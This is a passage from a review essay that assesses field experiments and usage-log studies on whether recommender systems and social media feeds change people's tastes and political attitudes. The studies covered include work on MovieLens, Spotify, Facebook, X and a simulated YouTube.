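In a field experiment, researchers change the recommendations that users of a working service receive and record what those users choose over the following weeks or months. Anchoring matters less here than in the laboratory, because the main outcome is usually what people watch or play rather than how they rate it. These experiments leave little doubt that recommendations change what people watch and hear, but they are much weaker evidence about taste. Most did not try to measure it, and the two that came closest had no comparison group that went without the new music.

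### Three groups of films on MovieLens

A recommendation draws someone's attention to a film and also gives her a reason to think she will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these two effects on MovieLens, a site where people find films to watch elsewhere and come back later to rate them.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list in threes. From each three they randomly put one film in a control group, one in an exposure-only group and one in a recommended group. Every user therefore had 250 films in each group, with about the same predicted ratings across the three groups.

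Only films from the recommended group could appear among the eight "top picks" at the top of her home page. When she visited, the site also surveyed her about ten films from the recommended and exposure-only groups, showing each film's title and poster but no predicted rating. For each film she hadn't seen, she reported the rating she expected to give it and how sure she was. Answering required her to think about the film, so the survey also served as the exposure. Control films appeared in neither place, although she could still come across them in other ways.

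The experiment ran for about six months in 2021. The team described its plan in *The Value of Recommender Systems* (2021) while still collecting data. Of the 4,572 people the researchers targeted, the main analysis covers 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. The table gives the share of films that these participants watched, counting only sets of three films in which at least one appeared in the survey or the top picks.

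| Group of films | In the survey? | In the top picks? | Share watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | Yes | No | 1.4% |
| Recommended | Yes | Yes | 3.2% |

Exposure added 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation added another 1.8. The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the gain over control films, but the results table shows it as the gain over exposure alone. Each group contained about 30 films per user. Over the whole experiment, the average user watched one of her recommended films, while control films were watched about once for every three users.

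These figures depend on how the researchers count viewings, which MovieLens can't observe. The table counts a film as watched only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date during the experiment. If every new rating counts as a viewing, exposure adds 1.1 points and a recommendation another 1.3. That method probably overstates the effect of exposure, because a survey question about a film can prompt someone to rate it even if they saw it years ago. Recommendations had a clear effect beyond exposure with either method.

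### Information or a better place on the page

Aridor and colleagues attribute the extra effect to information. Users were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. Each extra star of expected rating was associated with about a 1 percentage point higher chance of watching, and moving from the least certain to the most certain answer was associated with an increase of about 3 points. Recommendations also led users to look up films. Users opened the details page, which has the trailer, cast and synopsis, for about 5.7% of recommended films, compared with 1.2% of control films. Exposure alone did not change how often they opened it.

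The direct evidence that recommendations changed people's beliefs is weaker. The researchers asked about the same films in two consecutive surveys to compare answers before and after a recommendation. On average, recommendations had no detectable effect on how sure people were or on how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. The researchers found an effect only for films that people had been unsure about. For the films people were least sure about, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought their expected rating 0.055 stars closer to the prediction.

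These are small changes. Using the links between beliefs and viewing given above, and assuming that all of the movement in expected ratings was upwards, they would increase viewing by about

(0.055 × 1) + (0.017 × 3) ≈ 0.1 percentage points,

when the effect to be explained is 1.8. The true effect on beliefs is probably larger. As Aridor and colleagues point out, someone whom a recommendation wins over completely will watch the film, and the second survey then can't ask what she expects of it. People who opened the details page also changed their beliefs more than others did.

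Still, some of the 1.8 points may come from the top row giving films better exposure than the survey did. Users saw the top row when they were looking for something to watch, could go straight from a poster to the trailer, and might see the same poster on their next visit. The survey appeared before they reached the home page, and they couldn't click on its posters. If so, recommendations work partly by getting users to consider a film at the right moment. To separate this effect from that of the information a recommendation conveys, the researchers could have put some films in the top row with a label saying that the site had chosen them at random.

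Neither reading involves a change in taste, only in a user's consideration set or her beliefs. Later versions of the paper reach the same conclusion about information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026) adds that the effect of recommendations on beliefs and viewing is particularly strong among less experienced consumers. That is what one would expect if recommendations inform people, since those who know less about films have more to learn. (Less experienced viewers may also have less settled tastes, so the pattern doesn't exclude the other explanation.)

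The experiment could not have detected a general change in taste, because the researchers randomised films rather than people. Suppose six months of top picks made a user fonder of thrillers. She would then watch more thrillers from all three groups of films, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change. To detect it, researchers would need to give different people different kinds of recommendations.

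The study does describe one way recommendations could appear to change people's tastes. MovieLens has scores for how well each of 1,128 tags fits a film, and the researchers used these to measure how similar films are. The closest films to *John Wick*, for example, are its first two sequels and *The Equalizer*. Watching a film seemed to teach people something about how much they would like similar ones, whereas a recommendation alone did not. A viewer who watches *John Wick* because it is in her top picks may therefore feel surer about *The Equalizer* and watch it without another recommendation. Her record would show a growing interest in action films, although she has only learned more about what she enjoys.

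A much larger experiment, on 8.5 million Netflix users, is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues found that improving the recommender increased total viewing and made people rely more on recommendations. It also shifted viewing from the most popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. This could easily happen without any change in tastes, since a better recommender is better at finding less famous films that suit each person. But viewing would shift in the same direction if people's tastes were becoming more individual, and totals of what people watched can't distinguish between the two explanations.

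### Two weeks of podcast recommendations on Spotify

An experiment on Spotify did randomise people, and the researchers also followed them after it ended. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed this test on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network filled the shelf with ten podcasts, chosen mainly by the music each person listened to. The other group got the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country.

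The personalised shelf increased podcast streams by 29%, but streams were rare with either shelf, at about 10 per 100 users with the personalised one and about 8 with the other. The whole increase came from more people trying a podcast. People who would have tried one with either shelf played slightly fewer with the personalised one.

The researchers also measured how varied each person's listening was, using a quantity called Shannon entropy:

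diversity = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …),

where each s is the share of a person's streams in one of Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who divides her listening evenly between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf. That is a drop of about 0.07, roughly the difference between an even split and a split of 69% to 31%. Meanwhile, the differences between one listener and another grew by 6%. Personalisation seemed to be giving each person a narrower range of podcasts and moving people further apart.

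This is weak evidence that anyone's interests narrowed. People who tried podcasts only because of the personalised shelf played an average of 1.5 of them, so the score is often based on one or two shows. It also depends on how a show's makers label it. One play of a podcast tagged as both comedy and true crime counts as an even split, while one play of a podcast tagged only as comedy scores 0. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the drop came from people playing shows with fewer tags. They contrast their results with an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender left individual variety the same or slightly greater and made overall consumption more concentrated. The two studies used different algorithms and measured diversity differently, so there is probably no general rule about whether recommenders narrow what people consume.

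The two groups saw different shelves only on the home screen, but people with the personalised shelf also played 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as the search page and their own libraries. These streams were also about 3% less varied. Of the experiment's results, these bear most directly on taste, and Holtz and colleagues take them to suggest that recommendations may affect people's preferences.

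A simpler explanation is that people were going back to shows they had found on the shelf. Spotify hid the shelf as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so a listener who enjoyed the first episode of a history podcast couldn't return to the shelf for the second and might well have searched for the show by name. Only her consideration set would have to change for her to do this, and listening in the rest of the app would then show the same pattern as listening from the shelf.

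The researchers tracked everyone until mid-July, about two and a half months after the test ended. The differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, both on the home screen and elsewhere. People with the personalised shelf had followed 51% more podcasts during the test, but following a show seems to have done little to preserve the differences. Holtz and colleagues conclude that a short period of personalised recommendations did not change long-term listening, either by changing what people looked for or by changing what the system later recommended. The finding about later recommendations contrasts with the content-platform experiment described earlier, in which a recommender that had learned from a temporary campaign seemed to prolong the campaign's effects.

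Only the first few weeks of the follow-up compare people who had recently had different shelves and now had neither. In late May, Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in a less prominent position, so the groups could have become more alike after that because the people who had started with popular podcasts were catching up. The experiment also had no group without podcast recommendations, so it would have missed any taste for podcasts that both shelves created equally.

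### Six weeks of exploring a genre

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, recruited active Spotify users who agreed to explore a new genre. They asked each person to pick one they were curious about from a list of 13, with the genres furthest from that person's current listening at the top. Classical was the most popular choice.

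Each person then received a playlist from the chosen genre. The system scored every track on how well it matched the music she already played most and on how typical it was of the genre, using audio features such as energy and danceability. It combined the scores as

score = w × match with her taste + (1 − w) × typicality,

and picked the tracks that scored highest. The researchers randomly set w to 0.8 for some people and 0.2 for others. Take a gentle piano piece that scores 0.3 for its match with a rock fan's taste and 0.9 for typicality, and a loud orchestral finale that scores 0.8 and 0.4. With w at 0.8, the finale wins by 0.72 to 0.42. With w at 0.2, the piano piece wins by 0.78 to 0.48. The first group therefore began near their existing tastes, and the second began closer to the heart of the genre.

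The researchers saved the playlist to each participant's Spotify account and asked participants to listen to it for a week. In three more sessions over the rest of the six weeks, participants could move a slider that controlled w and get a new playlist. The study includes 338 people who completed at least two sessions, and 251 of them completed all four. The researchers did not invite some of the least engaged people back for the last two sessions, so the results for the full six weeks come from a fairly keen group.

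The starting playlist had a small effect. In the second session, people who had started with the more typical playlist set the slider about 0.08 lower than the others, although the two starting values had been 0.6 apart. In later sessions the starting point made little difference. Individuals moved the slider a good deal before most settled near the middle. Showing people where their previous playlist had been did not keep them near it.

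This experiment tested whether a default sticks. The default's effect faded, which shows that people didn't simply accept what the system gave them first. The experiment is weaker evidence about taste, because both groups had chosen the genre they were exploring. Someone who came to love classical music might set the slider towards typical pieces, or towards pieces that suited her and find many of them.

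To look for changes in taste, Liang and Willemsen compared the tracks that people played most on Spotify at the beginning and end of the six weeks. These top tracks moved "somewhat closer" to the chosen genre. A study of taste needs this kind of measure because it covers people's listening in general, not just their use of the tool. But the shift could have happened in several ways without anyone's taste changing.

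The most obvious explanation is that people were playing the playlists, which were in their Spotify accounts and which the researchers had asked them to listen to. Of the participants, 86% reported playing the first week's playlist at least twice, and 55% reported the same for the third. Playing a classical playlist enough times will put classical tracks among a person's most-played, whether she loves them or is just doing what a paid study asked.

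Participants also chose genres they were already curious about, so someone who signed up for six weeks of classical music might have started listening to it without the tool. Every participant explored a genre, so there was no comparison group to test this.

Ordinary variation in listening could also produce a shift. The genres at the top of the list were those furthest from what a person had been playing, and people mostly chose from the top. Suppose a listener's music usually has an average energy of 0.7, but she has played louder music for a couple of months and the average is now 0.8. Classical music, at perhaps 0.2, is 0.6 away from her recent listening. When her listening returns to normal, the gap will shrink to 0.5, and she will seem to have moved towards classical music even if she hasn't heard any.

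Participants' own reports don't settle the matter. Over the sessions, they found the playlists better suited to their tastes and slightly more helpful for exploring the genre, but both changes could mean they were learning to use the slider. If they had been growing fonder of the genre, one might have expected their satisfaction with the playlists to rise, but it did not rise significantly. However, each session's playlist was different, and novelty may have made the first one more appealing.

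### Attitudes to electronic music

Lorenzo Porcaro and colleagues directly measured listeners' attitudes to electronic music. They gave 110 people, most of whom had little interest in the genre, 20 listening sessions over four weeks, and also followed them for the four weeks before and the four weeks after. Some people heard a highly diverse selection of tracks and others a much more uniform one.

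The researchers measured explicit attitudes by asking people how open they were to listening to electronic music. They also measured implicit attitudes, which psychologists usually infer from how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs. They reported that diverse recommendations increased openness to the genre, and that listeners' implicit associations with it weakened, whether positive or negative. They suggested that such effects may last.

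The comparison between diverse and uniform selections is fair evidence about the effect of diversity, but not about the effect of listening to electronic music, because everyone listened to it. The change in implicit attitudes is especially hard to interpret without an unexposed group, because such measures are noisy. People with extreme scores on a first test tend to have less extreme ones on the next, so strong associations in both directions would appear to weaken even without any listening. Repeated questions about electronic music may also have made people more curious about it. In the Danish daikon trial, the comparison children also ended up eating much more daikon.

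Openness also differs slightly from liking, since someone might become more willing to try electronic music only because her beliefs about it have changed.

### Why podcast effects faded and listening to a genre shifted

The effects of Spotify's podcast shelf faded within weeks, while the people exploring a genre ended up with slightly different top tracks. Repetition probably explains part of the difference. The podcast shelf disappeared after a single play, and most people play a podcast episode only once. The genre playlists stayed in people's accounts for a week or more at a time, and many people played them repeatedly. The laboratory experiments on music suggest that liking grows through repeated hearings spread over weeks, so we would expect one podcast episode to have very little effect.

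Choice may matter too. People in the genre study wanted to get to know the music, so they had a reason to keep listening when a piece seemed dull at first. The Spotify users had not asked for podcasts. Many of them must have tried one because it was offered, found it tolerable and gone back to their music. Choice also makes the genre result hard to trust, because the people most willing to explore a genre are also most likely to have moved towards it without help.

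A less interesting explanation is that the researchers took their measurements at different times. Liang and Willemsen recorded top tracks in the final session, just after people had listened to the previous playlist. Holtz and colleagues also found clear effects at that stage of their podcast experiment. If they had stopped measuring on the last day of the test, they would have reported more listening throughout the app and no sign of fading. Nobody knows whether the shift in top tracks would have survived two months without new playlists, so it would be a mistake to call it lasting.

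The two experiments also make different comparisons. The podcast figures are differences between two randomly chosen groups, so any change shared by both groups cancels out. The shift in top tracks is a change over time in one group, so it includes the effects of everything else that happened to those people during the six weeks. The second method could easily show a larger effect even if both experiments changed people's tastes equally.

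A fairly small change to the genre study would deal with most of these problems. Researchers could ask each participant to name two genres they would like to explore, then assign them one at random. Curiosity and ordinary variation should then affect both genres equally. After six weeks, the researchers would delete the playlists, wait two months, and check whether participants' listening had moved further towards the assigned genre than towards the other. Participants might still play the assigned genre more only because they know more of its artists, so the researchers would also need to ask them to choose between unlabelled tracks from the two genres.

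## Field experiments with social media feeds and political attitudes

Researchers have studied how feeds affect political attitudes much more thoroughly than how they affect taste. In several experiments, they randomly assigned thousands of people to different feeds and then asked about their opinions instead of inferring them from clicks. Most of these experiments found small effects or none.

Politics is a harder test of a recommender's influence than taste because people hold political attitudes more firmly. Many adults have supported the same party for years, and they also hear about politics from television, family and colleagues. Someone who is neutral about jazz has no such loyalty, and her music service may supply most of the music she hears. Recommendations might therefore change her taste in music even if they can't change her opinion of a political party.

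A political post also differs from a song in that it usually makes a claim, so it can change someone's opinion by changing her beliefs. If she reads that inflation is rising, she may rank it higher among the country's problems without valuing anything differently. A change in political opinion is therefore weak evidence that a feed could change someone's tastes.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

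During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of experiments with outside academics. For three months, one of these experiments replaced the usual algorithmic feed of some consenting users with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, while others kept the algorithmic feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

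The chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). People also spent much less time on both platforms and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how divided people were on issues, or in affective polarisation, which is hostility between supporters of opposing parties.

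Other experiments in the project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Facebook cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for 23,377 users. This had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude, including opinions of candidates and belief in false claims. In another experiment, Facebook hid all reshared posts. Iyer reports that this reduced untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5% without a significant change in polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found no detectable effects on attitudes or turnout from six weeks without political adverts.

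These results are good evidence against large, quick effects from the changes tested. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm has no effect, because a chronological feed is not neutral. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* makes this criticism, noting that people liked the chronological feed less and saw more untrustworthy content on it. If untrustworthy content makes people more hostile and civility makes them less hostile, the two changes could have cancelled out.

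The experiments also changed the feeds of individual users while the rest of the platform stayed the same. Someone with a chronological feed still saw posts that her friends had found through their algorithmic feeds, and those friends were still writing for an audience with algorithmic feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that an algorithm may influence attitudes indirectly by rewarding certain kinds of posts, which changes what people write. An experiment can't detect this if both groups read posts written under the same incentives.

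### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching users of X, formerly Twitter, from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one and vice versa. X let users choose between the algorithmic feed, called "For you", and the chronological one, called "Following", so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. In July 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% of them were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

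This created four groups. The table gives the averages for the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. The last two rows cover only the 2,387 whose lists of followed accounts were analysed.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
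| Share Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Follow a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

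Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index, which shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. The same index changed by only 0.02 standard deviations, in the conservative direction if anything, which could easily be due to chance. This part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so it would probably have detected a reversal of 0.12. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people said they supported.

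In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among people who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, the figure was 89%. About 21.8% of participants dropped out between the two surveys, at almost the same rate for both assigned feeds. The rate was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among people who didn't (20.9%). The researchers recalculated their results under pessimistic assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts did not explain the findings.

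### Why switching it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the algorithm shows people and whom they then follow. They compared the first 100 posts in each person's two feeds. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

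People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative accounts, especially activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so posts from these new accounts would still appear if the person turned the algorithm off. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

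A simple formula shows why this matters for the experiments on Facebook and Instagram:

opinion = a + b × algorithm + c × accounts.

Here "algorithm" is 1 if the algorithm is on now and 0 if it isn't, "accounts" is the number of accounts the person follows because of it, and a, b and c are fixed numbers. Suppose b is 0 and c is 0.03. A new user of the algorithm follows four such accounts, and her opinion moves by 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. Another user, who followed the same four accounts years ago, turns the algorithm off. She still follows them, so her opinion doesn't change.

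An experiment that switches the algorithm off for some existing users will therefore find no effect, even though the algorithm has moved all of them by 0.12. Both groups had used the algorithm for years, so its past influence is the same in each and cancels out in the comparison. To measure that influence, researchers need people who have not used it. The same would be true of the jazz listener, with her saved playlist and followed artists.

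New follows can't easily explain the whole result, though. The algorithm raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, but it moved opinion of Zelensky by 7.4 points. Even if every new follower had changed their mind about him, that would explain only half of the shift. People who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, and both figures have wide margins of error. Still, the posts the algorithm supplied probably changed some minds directly. If so, switching it off should have undone part of the effect, unless opinions tend to last once formed. That seems likely, since people can remember a damaging story about a politician after their feed changes.

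Another possibility is that the two kinds of user respond differently. People who had chosen the chronological feed were more often college-educated, somewhat older and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

People who switched to the algorithm ended up close to its long-time users on all three political questions in the table. This gives some further support to the idea that the algorithm has a lasting effect on people fairly quickly, and little more effect after that. But these groups were never randomly assigned, so the match could be a coincidence.

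The experiment also didn't switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again for anyone, so the persistence of the effect is an inference from two different groups of people. Researchers could test it directly by returning half of the people newly switched to the algorithm to the chronological feed and surveying everyone again a few months later.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

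YouTube's critics often claim that its recommendations lead people towards extreme opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in four experiments with 8,883 people in total, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

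In three of the experiments, each person watched an assigned video and then chose up to four more, one at a time, from sets of four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while for others the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. The researchers surveyed people about a week before the session and again immediately after it.

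The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the liberal share of the videos people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But most effects on policy attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero, in experiments that could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions were both in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 in a conservative direction and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

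Slanting the recommendations may have had little effect on attitudes because it had little effect on what people watched. Those who made all four choices watched, on average, only about 0.25 to 0.5 extra videos from their own side. The opening video made a bigger difference, so videos could change opinions. The gap in attitudes between moderates who started with a liberal video and those who started with a conservative one was in some cases two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect.

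In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose every video. Some people watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme, and others watched one that stayed at the same level. Here too, they found little sign that more extreme sequences changed attitudes. They had also checked YouTube's real recommendations on these issues, which tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

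The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for an experiment on persuasion but very short compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or effects on small groups of especially susceptible people. Gun control and the minimum wage are also familiar issues, and opinions may be easier to change on subjects people have thought about less.

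### Moving hostile posts up and down

Most of these experiments changed the source, order or political side of the posts people saw. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed how much hostile content they saw. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension that could reorder a person's feed on X as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features, as about one in ten did before the intervention.

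The study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days with their normal feeds, some people spent a week with hostile posts moved far down their feeds, which cut their exposure by 91%. In a parallel experiment, others saw 23% more hostile posts than usual. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. The day after the experiment ended, people rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

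Seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them feel 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say that each change is equivalent to about three years of the long-term trend in American party hostility. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the trend is slow. A two-degree change is small, and the confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The similar result in the opposite direction makes the finding more convincing.

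People were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. We don't know whether the warmth lasted. When hostile posts were moved down, people reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant change in either emotion. Some of the effect on mood therefore seems to have disappeared almost immediately.

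Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested similar changes for much longer in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a desktop computer to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insulting or outraged posts. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

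Across all five alternatives, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees. Most other outcomes, including news knowledge, well-being and empathy for the other side, did not change detectably. Stray and colleagues expect that the effect could be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would also get it on their phones and writers would have a reason to post differently. Responses fell from 5,700 in the survey before the election to 3,739 in the final one in January, but the researchers found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed.

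The alternative feeds also reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased active use of X by 0.32 minutes. A less polarising feed doesn't always reduce engagement on a platform, at least at this scale.

In *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues describe another experiment on X, a 28-day study that used a specially built app and removed particular people from the feed. They conclude that blocking political leaders made people less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources. About half of the participants dropped out, so this result is less secure than the others.

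### Why the experiments disagree

The length of the experiments explains little of why their results differ. Three months of a chronological feed on Facebook did not detectably change attitudes, but seven weeks of the algorithmic feed on X did. One week without hostile posts made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, and six months of the alternative feeds had roughly the same effect. Effects might still build up over years, as they did when people who moved house slowly changed the brands they bought, but none of these experiments could detect that.

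The platform probably matters more. On X, 47% of posts in participants' chronological feeds and 50% in their algorithmic feeds were political. On Facebook, posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw, according to Iyer. The Facebook figure leaves out political posts without a news link, but the difference is still very large. Reordering a feed can't change political opinions much if little of it is about politics. X's algorithm also favoured one side in 2023, and another platform's might not.

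But switching the algorithm off had no effect on X either, so the platform can't be the whole explanation. The feed people were using when the experiment began explains that result better. It also helps explain why the chronological feed had no effect on Facebook, where people had been using the algorithm for years.

This explanation is less convincing for the experiment with like-minded sources, in which Facebook partly overrode people's earlier choices by reducing posts from friends, pages and groups they had chosen. Attitudes may have stayed the same because two-thirds of the like-minded posts remained and other media didn't change.

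The studies disagree somewhat less when we compare the same outcomes. X's algorithm changed opinions about policies and current events but not party support or affective polarisation, which also did not change in the Facebook experiments. Affective polarisation changed only when researchers altered the tone or kind of political posts in the feed. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly says that changing the political balance of what people see often has little effect, while targeting hostility has a measurable one. The size of the change to the feed may matter as much as its target. The re-ranking extension removed nine in ten hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the feed by only about three percentage points.

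### Values, beliefs or priorities

None of these experiments shows that a feed changed anyone's basic values. The results on X mainly concern priorities and opinions of current events. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that priorities can change while party identities stay the same.

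Information or attention alone can change a person's priorities. Suppose a woman used to see five posts a week about crime and now sees twenty. She may conclude that crime is rising, which is a change in her beliefs. Or crime may be the first problem that comes to mind when she answers a survey, which is a change in her consideration set. In either case, she may care about safety as much as she did before.

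The question about the Trump investigations also mixes belief with judgment. Respondents counted as finding the investigations unacceptable if they described them as, for example, contrary to the rule of law or an attempt to stop his campaign. Someone could come to agree with such a description after reading new claims about the prosecutors' motives, without changing her view of what makes a prosecution fair.

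Warmth towards the other party is closer to a taste, because it is a feeling about a group of people, but it also depends on what a person believes those people are like. A feed full of posts by Democrats wishing harm on Republicans may give a Republican a false idea of the average Democrat, and moving such posts down would correct it. To separate the feeling from the belief, researchers could give all participants the same accurate figures on how many people in each party support violence, then ask about warmth again. If the difference between the experimental groups remained, that would be better evidence that the feed had changed the feeling itself.

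X's algorithm increased both engagement and conservative opinions. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of promoting whatever holds people's attention. These results don't show that the algorithm changed people because doing so made them more predictable, as Russell's claim would require.

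## What usage records of deployed systems show

Streaming services and online shops keep records, or logs, of what people play, watch, buy and rate. These logs could reveal changes in taste that are too slow for an experiment of a few weeks or months to detect. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying subscribers in July 2019. *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, Way and colleagues, 2022) followed 100,000 American listeners for four years.

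The weakness of logs is that nobody assigned the recommendations at random. People chose whether to follow them, and the recommender determined much of what people saw.

### Selection and algorithmic confounding

If people who follow recommendations listen to a narrower range of music than people who ignore them, the recommendations may have narrowed their listening. There may also be a selection effect, in which people who want more of the same find recommendations more useful. *Follow the Guides* (2021), a study of the streaming service Deezer, concludes that the link between recommendation and consumption "depends on users, rather than the other way around". It sorts listeners into four types and reports that algorithmic recommendations and playlists made by editors may push variety in opposite directions, depending partly on the listener's type.

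The other problem is that a log records behaviour that the recommender helped to produce, which *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) calls algorithmic confounding. On Netflix, about 80% of viewing comes from recommendations, according to Aridor and colleagues. The problem affects companies too, because testing a new recommender on old logs tends to favour one that resembles the system that produced them.

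Someone who clicks on a recommended product might have found it without the recommendation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) examined Amazon products whose pages had a sudden surge of visitors. If interest in a product recommended on one of those pages was otherwise steady, the recommendation probably caused the extra clicks on it during the surge. By this method, recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks on "Customers who bought this also bought", and the researchers consider that an upper bound. Most of the other shoppers who clicked would probably have found the product anyway.

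A lasting change in a log can also come from the recommender learning what people already liked. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a temporary campaign in which a short-video app showed users videos of celebrities urging them to go to sleep, but late-night use rose by 14.75%. The recommender had learned that users already liked celebrity videos, but an analyst with only the log might think the campaign had given them that taste.

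Statistical models don't easily distinguish a change in a user's taste from new information about it. The Netflix model in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* allows for the effect of recommendations on choices, and it estimates a user's current preferences from what she has watched. If she watches a thriller because it was recommended, the estimate will change, whether her taste has changed or the model only has more data about it.

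### Do recommendations narrow what people choose?

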